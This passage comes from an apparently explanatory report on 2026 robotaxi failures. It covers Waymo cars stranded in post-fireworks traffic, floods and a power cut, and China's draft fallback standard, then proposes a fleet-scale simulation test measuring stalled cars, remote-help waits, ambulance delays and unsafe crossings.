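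China resumed robotaxi authorisations in July after suspending them for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft compulsory national standard, completed in June, addresses the problem more directly than California's emergency line. It would require a car to control itself sensibly with its onboard computers when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

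Waymo had further stoppages in San Francisco, with different triggers. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them. Better handling of dark traffic lights would not have helped the cars that ran out of battery. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that another car caught fire after driving over a lit firework.

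On 18 November, several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Reducing the fleet early is sensible because it limits how many cars can get stuck, but it depends on a forecast, which the company wouldn't have for a substation fire or an earthquake.

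By August Waymo operated in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that still encountered situations they had no set response for.

### Would a test have found it?

Most tests in the earlier sections use one vehicle. A tester who switched off a traffic light in front of a single Waymo would probably have seen it stop, ask for confirmation, receive an answer within a minute and cross safely. Repeating the test 299 times, one car at a time, would have produced 299 passes.

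Contests with several machines come closer but leave out important parts. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, each robot under manual control has its own operator, so no operator has to serve several robots at once. The spoofing test with eight drones had a shared cause of disruption but didn't check whether the drones got in one another's way. The power-network contest has the most similar structure, because a lost line shifts its load onto other lines much as a stopped car sends traffic into the next street. But its entrants controlled a power grid, so their scores don't measure how cars would perform.

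A suitable test would simulate the whole fleet along with the city's traffic and the remote staff. The tester would turn off a third of the traffic lights, then repeat the run with a failed mobile network and again with a failed cloud service. The largest number of cars standing in traffic lanes, the longest wait for remote help, and the delay to an ambulance crossing the affected area would be more useful measures than average trip time. Running the same scenario with 50, 200 and 1,000 cars would show the fleet size at which the queue starts to grow.

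The company could also test its real staff by sending them simulated requests at the rate it expects in a power cut. The safety case California requires already has to cover the expected fleet size, remote help's response times, and how the company rehearses its response to incidents. But these are separate items, so a manufacturer could describe each one without testing them together.

Such a test should also check how the whole fleet falls back. Waymo's plan on 20 December to have cars pull over, park and return in waves was sensible, but the company started it after the queue had formed. A tester could vary when the plan starts, for example by pausing new trips as soon as the average wait for help passes two minutes, and count how many cars still end up stopped in traffic lanes.

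Waymo introduced confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution", and a car that sends fewer of them may cross when a remote worker would have told it to wait. The test therefore has to count unsafe crossings as well as stationary cars. Otherwise, a software change that leaves fewer cars stationary could pass even if it causes more collisions.
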